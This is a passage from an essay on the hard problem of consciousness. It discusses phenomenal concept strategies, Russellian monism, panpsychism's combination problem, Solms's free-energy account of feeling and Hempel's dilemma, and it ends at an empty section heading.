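
Chalmers argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can identify a feature that physics explains and that also explains what we know about our feelings. Each account ascribes some special feature to us, such as having thoughts that contain feelings. If we can conceive of a zombie without that feature, then physics does not explain why we have it, and the physicalist has only replaced one unexplained fact with another. If we can't, then zombies have the feature too. But zombies do not know what we know about our feelings, so the feature can't explain how we know it.

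The dilemma depends on this last claim. To support it, Chalmers imagines a zombie version of Mary, who also leaves her room and sees a tomato. She gains the ability to sort red things from others, and she may think "I am in this state now". But she has no conscious experience, so she does not learn what red looks like.

He makes the same point about Papineau's quotation marks. Suppose an engineer builds a brain that can put one of its own states, N, into a thought of the form "that state: N". She then replaces N with another state, M, that does the same job. She would have no reason to think the brain now knows anything different, since it only ever had a way of pointing to whichever state it was in. The physical mechanism seems to explain how the brain points to its states, but not how it could know what a pain is like.

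Some physicalists answer that when Mary sees red, she too only learns to point to the state she is in. On the model in *What is a Phenomenal Concept?*, concepts of feelings work somewhat like "this" and "that". Someone who knew every objective fact about the universe might still not know what time it is now, and nobody takes this as evidence that "now" refers to something non-physical. Chalmers replies that such ignorance exists only from one point of view. If Mary wonders what time it is, a colleague who knows every physical fact also knows at what time she is wondering. But if he has never seen red, he doesn't know what the tomato looks like to her. That is a good reason to think Mary learns more than which state she is in.

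Other physicalists say that Zombie Mary learns as much as Mary does, but about some non-conscious state that plays the same role in her life. Chalmers allows that we might be able to conceive of such a creature, but says that when we think of a zombie we conceive of a different creature, one with no inner life at all.

Balog accepts both halves of the dilemma but denies that they threaten physicalism. If we describe the cook's thought as containing a pain, we can explain what the cook knows, but nobody can deduce that description from physics. If we describe the thought as one pattern of nerve activity inside another, the description follows from physics but doesn't explain what the cook knows. If physicalism is true, these are two descriptions of one fact, and Balog's account predicts the gap between them for the same reason that it predicts the gap between nerves and pain.

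Chalmers considers this circular, because Balog has to assume that the gap between the two descriptions does not show that they describe two different things. Balog replies that his own argument is just as circular, because he assumes that it does. She calls this a stalemate, in which each side can answer the other if allowed to keep its own assumptions. She thinks only comparing the two theories as wholes, by how simple they are and how much they explain, could settle the matter.

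A stalemate leaves physicalism unrefuted, because anyone who argues against it from the gap between physical descriptions and feelings has to show that such gaps always mean something non-physical exists. But a stalemate doesn't explain why the cook feels anything. Balog's explanation of the gap starts with a thought that contains a feeling, and she grants that no physical description explains what it is like to have such a thought.

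### Why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens

Papineau thinks there is nothing here to explain. It makes no sense to ask why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, because a man cannot fail to be himself, though you can ask why he used two names. If pain is process B, it likewise makes no sense to ask why B comes with pain.

Papineau does not think that a deduction would explain any more than observation already lets us explain. We can learn by observation that injury causes both pain and B, and take this as evidence that pain and B are the same. We can then use the identity to explain why pain makes people pull away, since B does. Papineau considers what a deduction might add, and finds nothing that it would explain but an identity learned from observation would not.

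The question still seems sensible, he says, because even physicalists do not fully believe the identity. People say that fire "gives rise to" smoke, but nobody says that H₂O gives rise to water. Yet many professed physicalists say that the brain gives rise to feelings, as if feelings were something extra. Similarly, someone who knows that Cicero and Tully are the same man cannot make sense of Cicero existing without Tully. Physicalists who believe that pain is B should find a zombie equally absurd, but at first most of them do not.

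Papineau's favourite explanation is what he calls the antipathetic fallacy. When we think "seeing red is activity in V4", we often picture something red during the first half but not during the second, so the second half seems to leave the experience out. But a phrase can refer to an experience without producing one, just as we can refer to a fire without burning anything. The philosopher Pär Sundström objected that we find nothing odd in "seeing red is John's most noticeable experience at the moment", although only the first half tends to bring red to mind. Papineau suggests that we may picture red during the second half of Sundström's sentence too, without noticing, and he admits that the question needs more experiments.

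He also denies that the intuition is evidence for dualism, because people would have it whether or not dualism was true. This is the charge of coincidence again, which a dualist can avoid by holding that feelings affect the brain.

Papineau is right that no identity needs a cause or a mechanism to make it true. But we usually have no further questions about an identity because we can see how one thing comes to fit both descriptions. A biographer can tell us how a boy from Missouri became a river pilot and then a famous writer, and a chemist can show how H₂O does everything we knew water did. Nobody can give a similar account of B and pain. Papineau would say that we want one only because we still think of them as two things, and if the identity is true, he may be right.

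Even someone with no dualist intuitions can reasonably ask what the brain processes that are feelings have in common that other brain processes lack. The cook's brain does thousands of things at once, and many of them, such as adjusting blood pressure, are not feelings. Saying that each feeling is identical to some process does not answer the question. A physicalist could propose that a feeling is any process with a certain property F, but someone else could propose a slightly different property that fits every human brain equally well. The two proposals could imply different answers about whether Levine's aliens with D-valves are in pain.

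### What physicalists gain

If the phenomenal concept strategy works, the Mary and zombie arguments do not refute physicalism, and anyone persuaded by the causal argument can keep believing that the cook's pain is a brain process.

Even with this strategy, the laws of physics do not explain pain. To get from facts about the cook's nerves to the fact that the burn hurts, a physicalist needs the statement that process B is pain, which is neither one of the laws nor deducible from them. Papineau declines to explain the statement because he thinks identities need no explanation. Balog proposes a reason why nobody can explain it, and she suggests that we may be unable to understand consciousness.

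Chalmers says that this kind of physicalism still counts as materialism but gives up much of its spirit, because the way it explains feelings is very similar to dualism. Both physicalists and dualists would have to write down the laws of physics and then add, for every kind of feeling, a statement of which physical process goes with it. The physicalist would treat each statement as an identity, while the dualist would treat it as a further law of nature.

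## Feeling and matter as two aspects of one thing

Dual-aspect monists think any list that only pairs brain processes with feelings leaves something out. In their view, the cook's pain and the activity in the cook's nerves are two aspects of one underlying thing, and someone who understood that thing might see why it has both.

Several nearby views are easy to confuse with this one. They differ mainly in what they take to be basic.

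| View | What is basic |
|---|---|
| Property dualism | Physical properties and feelings, with laws of nature connecting them |
| Dual-aspect monism | One reality that has a mental and a physical aspect |
| Neutral monism | Something neither mental nor physical, which makes up both minds and bodies |
| Panpsychism | Matter that has feelings, perhaps very simple ones, at its most basic level |
| Idealism | Minds or experiences, on which everything physical depends |

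A property dualist needs laws to connect pains with brain processes, and can imagine a world with different laws in which a burn doesn't hurt, but a dual-aspect monist needs no such laws, just as nobody needs a law to keep the two faces of a coin together. Dual-aspect monism is less sharply separated from other views. For example, someone who thinks feeling is the inner aspect of all matter is both a dual-aspect monist and a panpsychist.

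### From Spinoza to Eddington

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza gave the view its classic form in his *Ethics*, which his friends published after his death in 1677. He thought that only one substance exists, which he called God or Nature, and that we know it under two "attributes", thought and extension (being spread out in space). For Spinoza, a circle in nature and the idea of that circle are one thing described in two ways, and so are a person's body and mind. On this view, one series of events leads from the stove to the cook's brain, and we can describe it in terms of bodies or in terms of ideas, so the burn doesn't cause the pain.

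Spinoza did not explain why there is any thought, because he took thought to be one of the basic attributes of what exists. He insisted that we cannot explain anything under one attribute by means of another, so he accepted something like Levine's gap. He also held that every body has a corresponding idea, and that all things are therefore animate to some degree.

Gustav Fechner, a German physicist, tried to measure how the two aspects vary together. In *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860) he compared mind and body to the two sides of a circle, which looks concave from inside and convex from outside. Nobody can stand in both places at once. Similarly, a person's inner processes appear to that person as feelings and to everyone else as nerve tissue. The comparison suits dual-aspect monists, but they lack an equivalent of the geometer's proof that a curve convex from one side must be concave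 from the other. Fechner proposed an equation to connect stimulus and sensation, which Stevens later wanted to replace with his power law, but Fechner could not show that a brain must have feelings.

Russell favoured neutral monism for a time. Kind, in *Pessimism about Russellian Monism*, quotes his 1921 description of the stuff of the world as "like a common ancestor" of mind and matter. He had earlier explained the idea with a Post Office directory, which lists the same people alphabetically and by street. Likewise, the same events could belong to a mind when we group them one way and to a physical object when we group them another.

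In *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928), the British astronomer Arthur Eddington illustrated the point about physics with an examination question in which an elephant slides down a grassy hillside. The student replaces the elephant with a mass of two tons, the hill with an angle of 60 degrees, and the grass with a coefficient of friction. These are all instrument readings, and so is the answer. Eddington thought physicists know the readings and nothing about what lies behind them, except that each of us knows that consciousness lies behind the readings an instrument would give for our own brain. He expected what lies behind other readings to be "of a nature continuous with" that, though without all the special features of human consciousness.

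### Three claims about physics and feeling

Philosophers now call such views Russellian monism, although they disagree about whether Russell held one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides Russellian monism into three claims.

1. Physicists describe the world only in terms of its structure and how it changes.
2. Some properties underlie that structure. Philosophers call them quiddities, from the Latin for "whatness".
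3. Quiddities make up feelings, or help to make them up.

In the Game of Life, a quiddity would be whatever "on" is. Stoljar has objected to the claim that physicists describe only structure. People who think structure is all there is accept that claim but deny that there are quiddities. A dualist could accept quiddities but think they have nothing to do with feelings.

Russellian monists escape the zombie argument because a being with the cook's structure but different quiddities would not be a complete duplicate of the cook. Mary's lessons covered only structure, so Russellian monists can also say that she didn't yet know the whole truth about the brain.

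The argument for connecting quiddities with feeling rests largely on simplicity. Goff compares physics to a black-and-white picture that we have to colour in. We know how to colour in one part, the brains of conscious creatures, and he thinks the simplest choice is to colour the rest the same way. But brains are a tiny and unusual sample of matter, and Russell himself left open what the rest is like.

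### Whether quiddities give feelings work to do

Papineau's causal argument implies that dualists must either add something to physics or accept that the cook's pain has no effects. Russellian monists think they can avoid both. Howell (2014), in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*, explains how with the example of a fragile glass. To call a glass fragile is to say that it tends to break when something hits it. Something about the glass itself must give it that tendency, and both the fragility and its basis can explain why the glass broke. Similarly, to give an electron's charge is to say how it tends to move other charged things. If a quiddity gives it that tendency, and quiddities make up the cook's pain, then the pain helps to move the arm towards the tap. The equations of physics need no change, because they already describe the effects of quiddities.

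Howell thinks this fails. Suppose, for simplicity, that the quiddity beneath negative charge is the look of red. In another possible world, the look of green could lie beneath negative charge, and red beneath something else, such as spin. In yet another, some negative charges could have red beneath them and others green, and all would behave in exactly the same way. Whatever makes them behave alike must be something they share, and the feeling beneath them is not the same. So even if the quiddity moves things, it does not do so because of what it feels like.

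One might answer that Barack Obama had the president's powers even though a different president could have held them. Howell replies that Obama had them because he was president, not because he was Obama. Other philosophers answer that a cause need not produce its effect in every possible world. A struck match lights a fire in our world, though it might not under other laws of nature.

That is a reasonable defence of the claim that quiddities are causes, but it helps much less with two older problems. James's objection still applies, because if feelings could change places without any change in behaviour, natural selection would not explain why burning hurts. The charge of coincidence also still applies. In *Why I Am Not a Type-F Monist*, which uses Chalmers's label for this kind of view, Tomasik (2017) argues that the inner nature of matter does not help explain why neurons connect in the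 patterns that lead people to believe they are conscious.

A Russellian monist can avoid this problem by saying that each quiddity has its causal role necessarily, so nothing could have the look of red and behave differently. Howell agrees that this would work, but thinks it removes the reason for adopting the view, because we can conceive of red without its causal role at least as easily as we can conceive of a zombie. A monist who denies that conceiving of red without its role shows it to be possible should let the physicalist say the same about zombies.

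Hiddleston (2017), in *Dispositional and categorical properties, and Russellian Monism*, questions whether anything is hidden beneath the roles. A mass of 1 kilogram is a property that a bag of sugar can have, and this property has features of its own. It is less than a mass of 2 kilograms, and anything that has it accelerates at 1 metre per second squared under a force of 1 newton. On his account, the property that plays the role of a 1-kilogram mass is just that mass, and no second, underlying property is needed. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a hidden property must always fill the role. A Russellian monist can still say that physicists identify the property by its features without learning everything about it, but must argue that there is more to learn.

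### If the quiddities are feelings

Panpsychist versions identify quiddities with feelings, but they don't attribute feelings like headaches to electrons. Goff suggests that experience is simpler in horses than in people and simpler still in chickens, and that feeling might keep fading through insects and bacteria to particles without ever disappearing. Most panpsychists deny that tables feel anything, even if the particles in them do.

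This makes it hard to see how the cook's pain arises. In an example William James gave in 1890, each of twelve men thinks of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together they stand, and however hard they think, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence. Similarly, even if every particle in the cook's brain feels something, it is not clear why there should also be someone who feels the burn. Philosophers call this the combination problem.

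The problem is especially troublesome for panpsychists because it resembles the argument that led many of them to reject physicalism. Aleksiev (2021) states the problem in the same form in *Explanatory Gaps against Physicalism and Panpsychism*. It seems conceivable that all the basic feelings exist without the cook's pain. If what is conceivable is possible, as Chalmers holds, panpsychism is false.

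One reply is that we can miss the parts of an experience. A taste may seem simple although it combines sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami, so a pain might consist of countless simpler feelings that we do not notice. This may answer the objection that pain doesn't seem to have parts, but it doesn't explain how separate subjects combine into one, because the five tastes already belong to one person. Some panpsychists, Goff among them, suppose instead that the whole universe has an experience, of which ours are aspects. They then have to explain how one mind divides into many.

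The physicists Gambini and Pullin (2025) propose in *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* that simple subjects merge when they become entangled, and that a person's consciousness belongs to an entangled system coupled to the brain's neurons. Two particles are entangled when the pair has a definite state although neither particle has one of its own. For example, the spins of a pair can add up to exactly zero in every direction while neither particle has a definite spin in any direction. Describing *n* entangled particles of this kind takes up to 2ⁿ numbers, which is more than a million for twenty particles.

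This is a better model of combination than James's twelve men, because an entangled whole has properties that its parts do not fix. But a warm, wet brain tends to destroy entanglement quickly, and nobody has found the kind of entangled system there that this model requires. The electrons in an ordinary atom are also entangled, so entanglement cannot be what distinguishes a cook from an atom. The equations also show only that the system has a single state, so the claim that it has a single subject is a further assumption.

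Aleksiev adds a problem that runs in the opposite direction. If everything consists of feelings, a panpsychist should be able to explain the physical world in terms of them. He doubts that anyone could do this for space and time. In ordinary geometry, the distance Δd between two points satisfies

Δd² = Δx² + Δy² + Δz²

In relativity, what all observers agree on is a different quantity, the interval between two events, which in the simplest case satisfies

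Δs² = c²Δt² − Δx² − Δy² − Δz²

where c is the speed of light. Light from the Moon reaches the cook's kitchen window about 1.3 seconds after it sets out, having travelled some 384,000 kilometres. Over that time cΔt is also 384,000 kilometres, so the interval between the light's departure and its arrival is zero.

Aleksiev argues that no feeling has this structure. Someone who saw nothing but red in every direction could not tell whether the surface was flat or curved. Richer experiences, such as a walk in the park, do involve distances, but no experience presents two far-apart events as separated by an interval of zero. If the basic feelings are like ours in this respect, someone who knew all of them could not deduce spacetime. Panpsychists who reject physicalism because nobody can deduce feelings from physics would then face a similar objection to their own view.

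A panpsychist might say that the basic feelings are very different from ours. Aleksiev answers that this makes the combination problem harder, because if all the basic feelings were sounds and all of ours were colours, we would not understand how one produced the other. A more promising reply, which he takes seriously, is that spacetime is whatever plays a certain role in physics. A pattern of causes and effects among feelings could then play that role, even if no single feeling had the pattern inside it, just as the bricks of an arch need not be arched. But the pattern would have to follow from what the feelings are like. Otherwise the panpsychist has added relations to the basic ingredients, and the world no longer consists of feelings alone.

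### If the quiddities are not feelings

Aleksiev rejects physicalism and panpsychism, but thinks Russellian monists may be right that something underlies structure. This could be something other than a feeling. Chalmers calls such properties "protophenomenal". There is nothing it is like to have one, but together, perhaps in the right arrangement, they make up feelings. Chalmers also requires that someone who knew all about these properties and their arrangement could deduce the feelings. Otherwise, any physicalist could call the properties of neurons protophenomenal.

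Philosophers often call this version physical or neutral, depending on how they describe the quiddities. Kind argues that these labels matter little, since the quiddities either are feelings or are not.

If the properties that underlie physical structure are not themselves feelings, the original gap may open again. We can ask why properties that feel like nothing should add up to something that hurts, however we arrange them. It also seems that Mary could learn about them in her black-and-white room and still not know what red looks like. Torin Alter replies that black-and-white books can convey structure completely, but perhaps not the properties that underlie it. He may be right, but nobody can say what these properties are, so neither side can check what would follow from them.

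The candidates philosophers have named do not look promising. Derk Pereboom mentions solidity, which Locke took to be what stops two bodies from occupying the same place, and the "prime matter" that Aristotle's followers thought all bodies share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that either would help, since it seems that Mary could understand solidity in her room. Sam Coleman's candidates are qualities such as redness, which on his view can exist without anyone feeling them. Such qualities are suited to explaining how a tomato looks, but he still has to explain what happens when someone becomes aware of the redness. If that is a matter of functional organization, he faces the same question as functionalists about why any feelings exist.

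Morris (2016), in *Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables*, raises a different doubt, about whether a physicalist can accept such quiddities (also called "inscrutables"). Barbara Montero had argued that they are physical enough for physicalism, because they underlie everything and consciousness is a very small part of everything. Morris points out that many Russellian monists think the same structure could have had different quiddities beneath it, or none. If so, our quiddities are needed only for feelings, not for our physics, and a physicalist should be suspicious of a basic ingredient with that special purpose.

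Alter and Coleman, in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties*, reply to the charge that quiddities are specially designed to produce feelings. They argue that we can identify a thing by its effects even if those effects are not what make it the thing it is. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier identified Neptune as the planet disturbing the orbit of Uranus, but Neptune would still have been Neptune if Uranus had not existed. Quiddities could likewise have a nature of their own, such as solidity, and produce feelings because of it. This is a good reply to the charge, but if the quiddities could be swapped for others, all the laws of physics could hold in a world without feelings, so the laws would not explain why ours has them.

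### A new name for dualism?

Tomasik thinks panpsychist versions of Russellian monism are really property dualism. He pictures dualism as a physical world with a yellow star, standing for feeling, attached to its side. The Russellian monist moves the star inside the physical things and says it is what they consist of. Chalmers, who takes the view seriously, concedes that "it can be seen as a sort of dualism", since it keeps a basic difference between structure and what underlies it.

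The accusation that this kind of panpsychism is really property dualism is only partly fair. A property dualist believes in two sets of basic properties and needs laws to connect them. A panpsychist of this kind believes in one set, and says that when physicists measure mass and charge they are measuring what those properties do. That is a real difference if the properties have their effects necessarily. If they could have had other effects, the panpsychist also needs laws to connect how the basic things feel with what they do.

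Kind makes the point with two imaginary philosophers, a dualist who is tired of being unable to explain how feelings have effects and a physicalist who is tired of arguments about zombies. Both become Russellian monists and seem to have escaped their problems. But the former dualist says that the quiddities are feelings and the former physicalist says that they aren't, so they still disagree about whether feeling is basic. Defenders of Russellian monism reply that it is meant as a framework for discussing that question and can be useful without answering it.

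### Information with two sides

In 1995 Chalmers suggested that the underlying thing might be information. He used the concept that the American engineer Claude Shannon developed for telephone engineering, in which information consists of differences between possible states. A switch with two equally likely states carries one bit, and a system with eight carries three bits, because 2³ = 8. When the cook looks at a tomato, the state of the brain's visual system and the cook's colour experience can each be placed in a three-dimensional space of possible states. Chalmers proposed that the two contain the same information, and that information, or some of it, has two basic aspects, one physical and one felt.

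The proposal could explain why the structure of colour experience matches what goes on in the brain, which Lyre's structuralism also tries to explain. But almost everything contains information in Shannon's sense. The stove's thermostat has a state for "too hot" and another for "too cool", and Chalmers was willing to consider that a thermostat has some extremely simple experience. If only some information has a felt aspect, we need a rule for which. Chalmers offered the proposal as a basic principle and admitted that it was speculative. If it were true, we could use it to say which things feel, but it would not explain why information has a felt aspect.

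### Solms and the feeling of uncertainty

The South African neuropsychologist Mark Solms is more ambitious because he wants to derive the felt aspect from physical laws. In *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, Solms (2021) compares brain activity and feeling to lightning and thunder. He says an electrical discharge causes both, so lightning does not cause thunder. In *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, Solms and Friston (2018) seek a physical theory of Nagel's "subjective character" by looking for the laws that underlie both aspects.

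A lightning discharge heats a narrow channel of air to tens of thousands of degrees within millionths of a second. The hot air glows and expands so violently that it sends out a pressure wave. A physicist who knew about the current could therefore predict both the flash and the bang. For the comparison to hold, Solms needs an underlying process from which someone could work out both the neurons' activity and the feeling.

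In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Solms (2019) says he thinks earlier researchers failed because they studied vision. People can perceive things without being aware of them, so he thinks an account of how the brain processes light will never show why seeing feels like something. He starts instead with affect, meaning pleasant or unpleasant feelings such as hunger, fear and pain, and suggests that a feeling can't exist without someone feeling it.

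He locates the source of affect in the upper brainstem. Damage to as little as two cubic millimetres there can abolish consciousness. Children born without a cortex smile, laugh, cry and prefer some toys to others, and electrical stimulation of the region has made a patient suddenly depressed. These findings make it hard to argue that the brainstem only keeps the cortex active. But they do not show that the brainstem feels anything on its own, because the children cannot tell anyone what they feel, and the patient, who could, had a working cortex.

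Solms's underlying process is the regulation of the body, which he describes with a theory by the British neuroscientist Karl Friston. Friston argues that anything that maintains itself, as a living body does, must keep a certain quantity low. He calls it variational free energy:

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)]

Here *o* is the signal that reaches the organism, and the sum runs over the states *s* that could have caused it. p(o, s) is the joint probability of the signal and a state under the organism's built-in model of the world. q(s) is the probability the organism currently gives to the state.

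Suppose an animal's burrow has good air 90 per cent of the time. The animal's carbon dioxide sensor reads "high" nine times out of ten when the air is bad, and one time in ten when it is good. Now it reads "high". The probability of bad air with this reading is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and that of good air with this reading is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the animal goes on expecting good air as before, the free energy is

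0.9 ln (0.9/0.09) + 0.1 ln (0.1/0.09) ≈ 2.08

If the animal revises its expectations to fifty-fifty, which is what the evidence supports, F falls to about 1.71. The animal can reduce F further only by moving to a place where the sensor reads "normal", after which F can fall to about 0.20. So an organism that keeps its free energy low will both learn about the world and act to keep its body in the states it needs.

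Nothing described so far requires feeling, and Solms agrees. He does not think that thermostats are conscious, and notes that our bodies regulate blood pressure without our feeling it. He thinks feeling arises when an animal has several needs and no ready-made response. The needs must stay separate, because an animal whose fear is 5 out of 10 and whose sleepiness is 9 out of 10 cannot add them into a total need of 14 out of 20 and meet it by sleeping. So they have to differ in quality, as thirst differs from fear. The brain also has to choose which need to act on. Someone trying to escape from a building filled with carbon dioxide cannot rely on habit, and finds the way out by noticing whether the sense of suffocation gets better or worse. Solms calls consciousness "felt uncertainty", because on his view growing uncertainty about whether a need will be met is unpleasant and shrinking uncertainty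 is pleasant.

Critics can object to the word "felt." The arithmetic shows only that the animal must register its needs, compare them and respond to changes. A hospital computer also records a patient's temperature and blood pressure in separate columns and never adds them up, yet nobody thinks the columns need to feel different from each other.

Solms answers that it is "perverse" to ask why affective arousal does not go on without any inner feel. If "affective arousal" means a state that someone feels, he is right, but then he has to explain why regulating a body produces affective arousal. If it means the process that regulates the body, the question is sensible. His claim that rising uncertainty "just is" bad for the organism is ambiguous in the same way. Rising uncertainty is bad for the organism's survival, but it does not follow that it feels bad.

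Solms also tries to explain why feelings belong to someone. A self-maintaining system has a boundary, which Friston calls a Markov blanket, and its insides affect the outside world only through that boundary. Solms says this gives the system a point of view that no other system can share. That may explain why one person cannot have another's pain. But he grants that not every system with such a boundary is sentient, so the boundary does not explain why pain exists at all.

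Finally, Solms accepts that a mechanism without consciousness could conceivably have done the same job. He replies that animals could also have moved without legs, and that this does not make legs mysterious. We should not, he says, demand more of an explanation of consciousness than of other explanations in biology. But someone who knows how a horse's legs are built and how its muscles contract can work out that the horse will walk. The corresponding question is whether someone who knew how the brain regulates the body could work out that this regulation feels like something. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Mark Solms' theory of consciousness* (2021) agrees that Solms is right to bring in affect, but remarks that doing so usually doesn't satisfy people troubled by the hard problem.

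Solms proposes to settle the matter by building an artificial conscious system. A machine that managed its own needs in unfamiliar situations would support his account of what feeling is for. But it would be as hard to tell whether the machine felt anything as it is to tell whether Levine's hydraulic aliens do.

Spinoza and Russell took the underlying thing to be more than mathematics can describe, but Solms takes it to be a function and expects its laws to be entirely mathematical. That makes it structure, so Chalmers's argument that structure entails only more structure applies to it directly. Solms can answer that feelings are functions, but then he is a functionalist and needs the functionalist's replies to that argument. His theory may still identify which brain processes are feelings and explain why those feelings track what is good and bad for the animal.

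### Where feeling is basic

Spinoza, panpsychists and Chalmers, in his proposal about information, all include feeling or thought among the basic features of the world. If someone solved the combination problem, their views might explain why the cook in particular feels pain, but only in terms of other feelings. None of these views explains why any feelings exist.

That need not be a fault. Physicists do not explain why electric charge exists, but they are justified in treating it as basic because they have used it to predict so many things. Panpsychists do not yet have that justification, since nobody has used the feelings of particles to predict which animals are in pain.

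Only two of the views would explain why feelings exist at all, if they succeeded. Solms tries to derive feeling from physical laws, but his derivation assumes feeling at the step where it should derive it. Some Russellian monists would instead explain feelings by quiddities, properties that underlie physical laws and are not themselves feelings, but they have not yet said what these properties are.

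## What a complete physical description would have to include

Jackson's Mary supposedly knows every physical fact before she sees red, and a zombie is supposedly identical to a person in every physical respect. Both arguments require the physical description to be complete. If Mary's books left out a physical fact that matters for seeing red, her surprise at a red tomato shows only that the books were incomplete.

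Stoljar argues in *Four Kinds of Russellian Monism* that anyone who claims to conceive of a zombie needs to know, at least in outline, what a complete physical description contains. He compares the claim to one about a huge box of fruit. We have evidence that the box contains citrus fruit, but nobody has looked through all of it. Someone claims to conceive of a box exactly like this one except that it has no apples. The claim is worthless, because this person doesn't know what else is in the box and so has conceived only of a box of citrus fruit with no apples.

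### Particles, laws and "that is all"

Chalmers and Jackson's inventory for their argument about water begins with the fundamental laws and the truths about every particle and field. Much of what follows from these describes the same things at a larger scale. For example, a cubic centimetre of water contains about 3.34 × 10²² molecules, each with a mass of about 2.99 × 10⁻²³ grams, so its mass is about 1 gram. Even this step needs a principle about how masses add up. A helium nucleus has about 0.75 per cent less mass than two separate protons and two separate neutrons, because the parts lose energy when they bind. Chalmers and Jackson allow anyone who worries about such principles to include them among the laws.

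Broad's archangel could then find the regions where matter moves as a unit, and so locate the stove, the pan and the cook. He could work out that the hand jerks away from the metal. People who think that physics leaves out feeling accept this, but say that he still could not work out that the burn hurts.

He couldn't yet rule out anything else, such as angels, because the truths about particles would still hold if angels existed. He also couldn't deduce that every living thing contains DNA, since some living things might not be made of particles. Chalmers and Jackson therefore add a clause that means roughly "that is all". They say that one world outstrips another if it contains a duplicate of the other as a proper part, but not vice versa. A world with our particles and one angel outstrips a world with only the particles. The added clause is that our world outstrips no world in which the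 physical truths hold.

If Chalmers is right that feelings are something extra, this clause is false, because our world contains everything in the zombie world plus feelings. An archangel who believed the clause would then wrongly deduce that the cook feels nothing. A posteriori physicalists can accept the clause because they think a zombie world is impossible. But then the clause must be about which worlds are possible, not which we can conceive of, and we can accept it in that sense only if we have already decided that zombies are impossible.

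### Who and when

The archangel now has a complete description of the world, but it doesn't tell him where he is in it or what time it is. He knows that life evolved on a certain planet at a certain time, but not that it evolved on this planet or in the past. If lakes of H₂O cover one planet and lakes of XYZ cover another, he cannot tell which liquid is in his own glass. Chalmers and Jackson add two statements, "I am A" and "now is B", where A is a description that fits only one person and B a description that fits only one time.

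These statements let the cook deduce "my left palm is the burnt one", but they do not seem to help with deducing what the burn feels like. Chalmers says that telling Mary where she is in the world leaves the gap as wide as before. This seems right, since she presumably already knew her own name and the date. We could also put the marker on a stone. A stone has a place and a time but no feelings, so having a place and a time cannot be what makes something feel.

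Last, Chalmers and Jackson add the feelings themselves. They need these even for some ordinary truths about objects, because knowing that a tomato is red arguably requires knowing what experiences it causes. They do not assume that the earlier items leave feelings out, and if the archangel could already deduce feelings from those items, the addition is redundant but harmless.

Chalmers and Jackson say this item should pick out each feeling by what it is like, not by its usual causes or effects. Someone who had never seen red could not fully understand an item worded this way, and Mary could not have learned it from black-and-white books. If a complete description of the world has to include such statements, no one can understand all of it without having had every kind of feeling it mentions.

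### Hempel's dilemma

The inventory assumes a finished physics, which nobody has. Physicists have not identified dark matter, and they have no accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. Carl Hempel pointed out that an unfinished physics makes it hard to define "physical".

If "physical" means "described by today's physics", physicalism is almost certainly false for a reason unrelated to feelings, since today's physics probably does not describe dark matter. If it means "described by the final physics", nobody knows what physicalism amounts to. If future physicists put feelings on their list of basic things, physicalism would turn out true even if dualists had been right about everything. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, summarizes Hempel's dilemma as the claim that there is no non-trivial way to formulate physicalism. It adds that Stoljar argued similarly in 2010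 that no thesis is both potentially true and deserving of the name.

An older definition avoided the problem because it was about language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the word "physicalism" to Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s, and says they are often thought to have held that every statement means the same as some physical statement. By that standard, a physical description is complete if we can translate statements such as "my hand hurts" into it, which few philosophers now think is possible.

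Hempel's dilemma is a smaller problem for the question of whether physics can explain feelings than for the definition of physicalism. Today's physics is unfinished, but Carroll has argued that the unfinished parts make no difference inside a brain. Chalmers and Jackson stipulate that fundamental mental things, if there are any, do not count as part of the final physics. This is fair, because a theory that lists feelings among its basic ingredients has not explained why any exist. Their stipulation still allows the final physics to include a basic property that is not a feeling and is unlike anything in today's physics.

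### Undiscovered physical properties

In 2001, Stoljar distinguished two meanings of "physical property." On the theory-based conception, it is a property that physical theory describes. On the object-based conception, it is a property that a full account of ordinary physical objects, such as a cook's pan, would have to include. Physical theory describes the pan's mass, but the pan may also have properties that no theory describes. Stoljar hopes that such properties could help explain feelings.

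The blog post *explaining supervenience* (2006) reprints the abstract of Stoljar's article, which presents the debate as four claims that cannot all be true:

1. If physicalism is true, someone could in principle deduce the truths about feelings from the physical truths.
2. Nobody could deduce them.
3. If physicalism is false, feelings have no effects.
4. Feelings have effects.

The first two claims imply that physicalism is false, and the third then implies that feelings have no effects. Stoljar thinks the claims all seem plausible only because we switch between the two conceptions. On the theory-based conception, it is plausible that nobody could deduce feelings, since Mary could study everything in the theories. But physicalism could be false in this sense and feelings could still have effects, because they might depend on properties that the pan and the brain have and the theories omit.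 On the object-based conception, feelings that were not physical probably would have no effects. But nobody has shown that we couldn't deduce feelings from all the properties that objects have, because nobody knows all of those properties.

A posteriori physicalists would reject the first claim instead. Stoljar's solution appeals to people who think, like Levine, that materialists owe us an explanation, and it gives them a reason to think one exists.

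Stoljar later developed a version that he calls Nagelian monism. On this view, physicists at the ideal limit of inquiry would describe properties that differ in kind from those in contemporary physics, and feelings are not basic but depend on these further properties. The name comes from Nagel, who wrote in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that the mental differs from the physical far more than the electrical does from the mechanical, and that we will need "entirely new intellectual tools".

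The electrical example shows why the idea is reasonable. In the early 1860s James Clerk Maxwell tried to explain magnetism with a mechanical model of tiny whirlpools in a medium that fills space. Physicists eventually accepted electric and magnetic fields as basic. Someone in 1800 who knew the position of every particle and all of Newton's mechanics could not have deduced what a magnet does, and this would have shown only that mechanics was incomplete.

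Chalmers can answer that fields, like everything else physicists have added, are still a matter of structure and change. He claims to know that this is true of all physics, including whatever nobody has discovered yet. Stoljar thinks that nobody has defined "structural" in a way that supports this claim. His objections make it reasonable to keep an open mind about what an ideal physics would contain, but they give no evidence that it would include anything that explains pain.

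### Laws that connect brains with feelings

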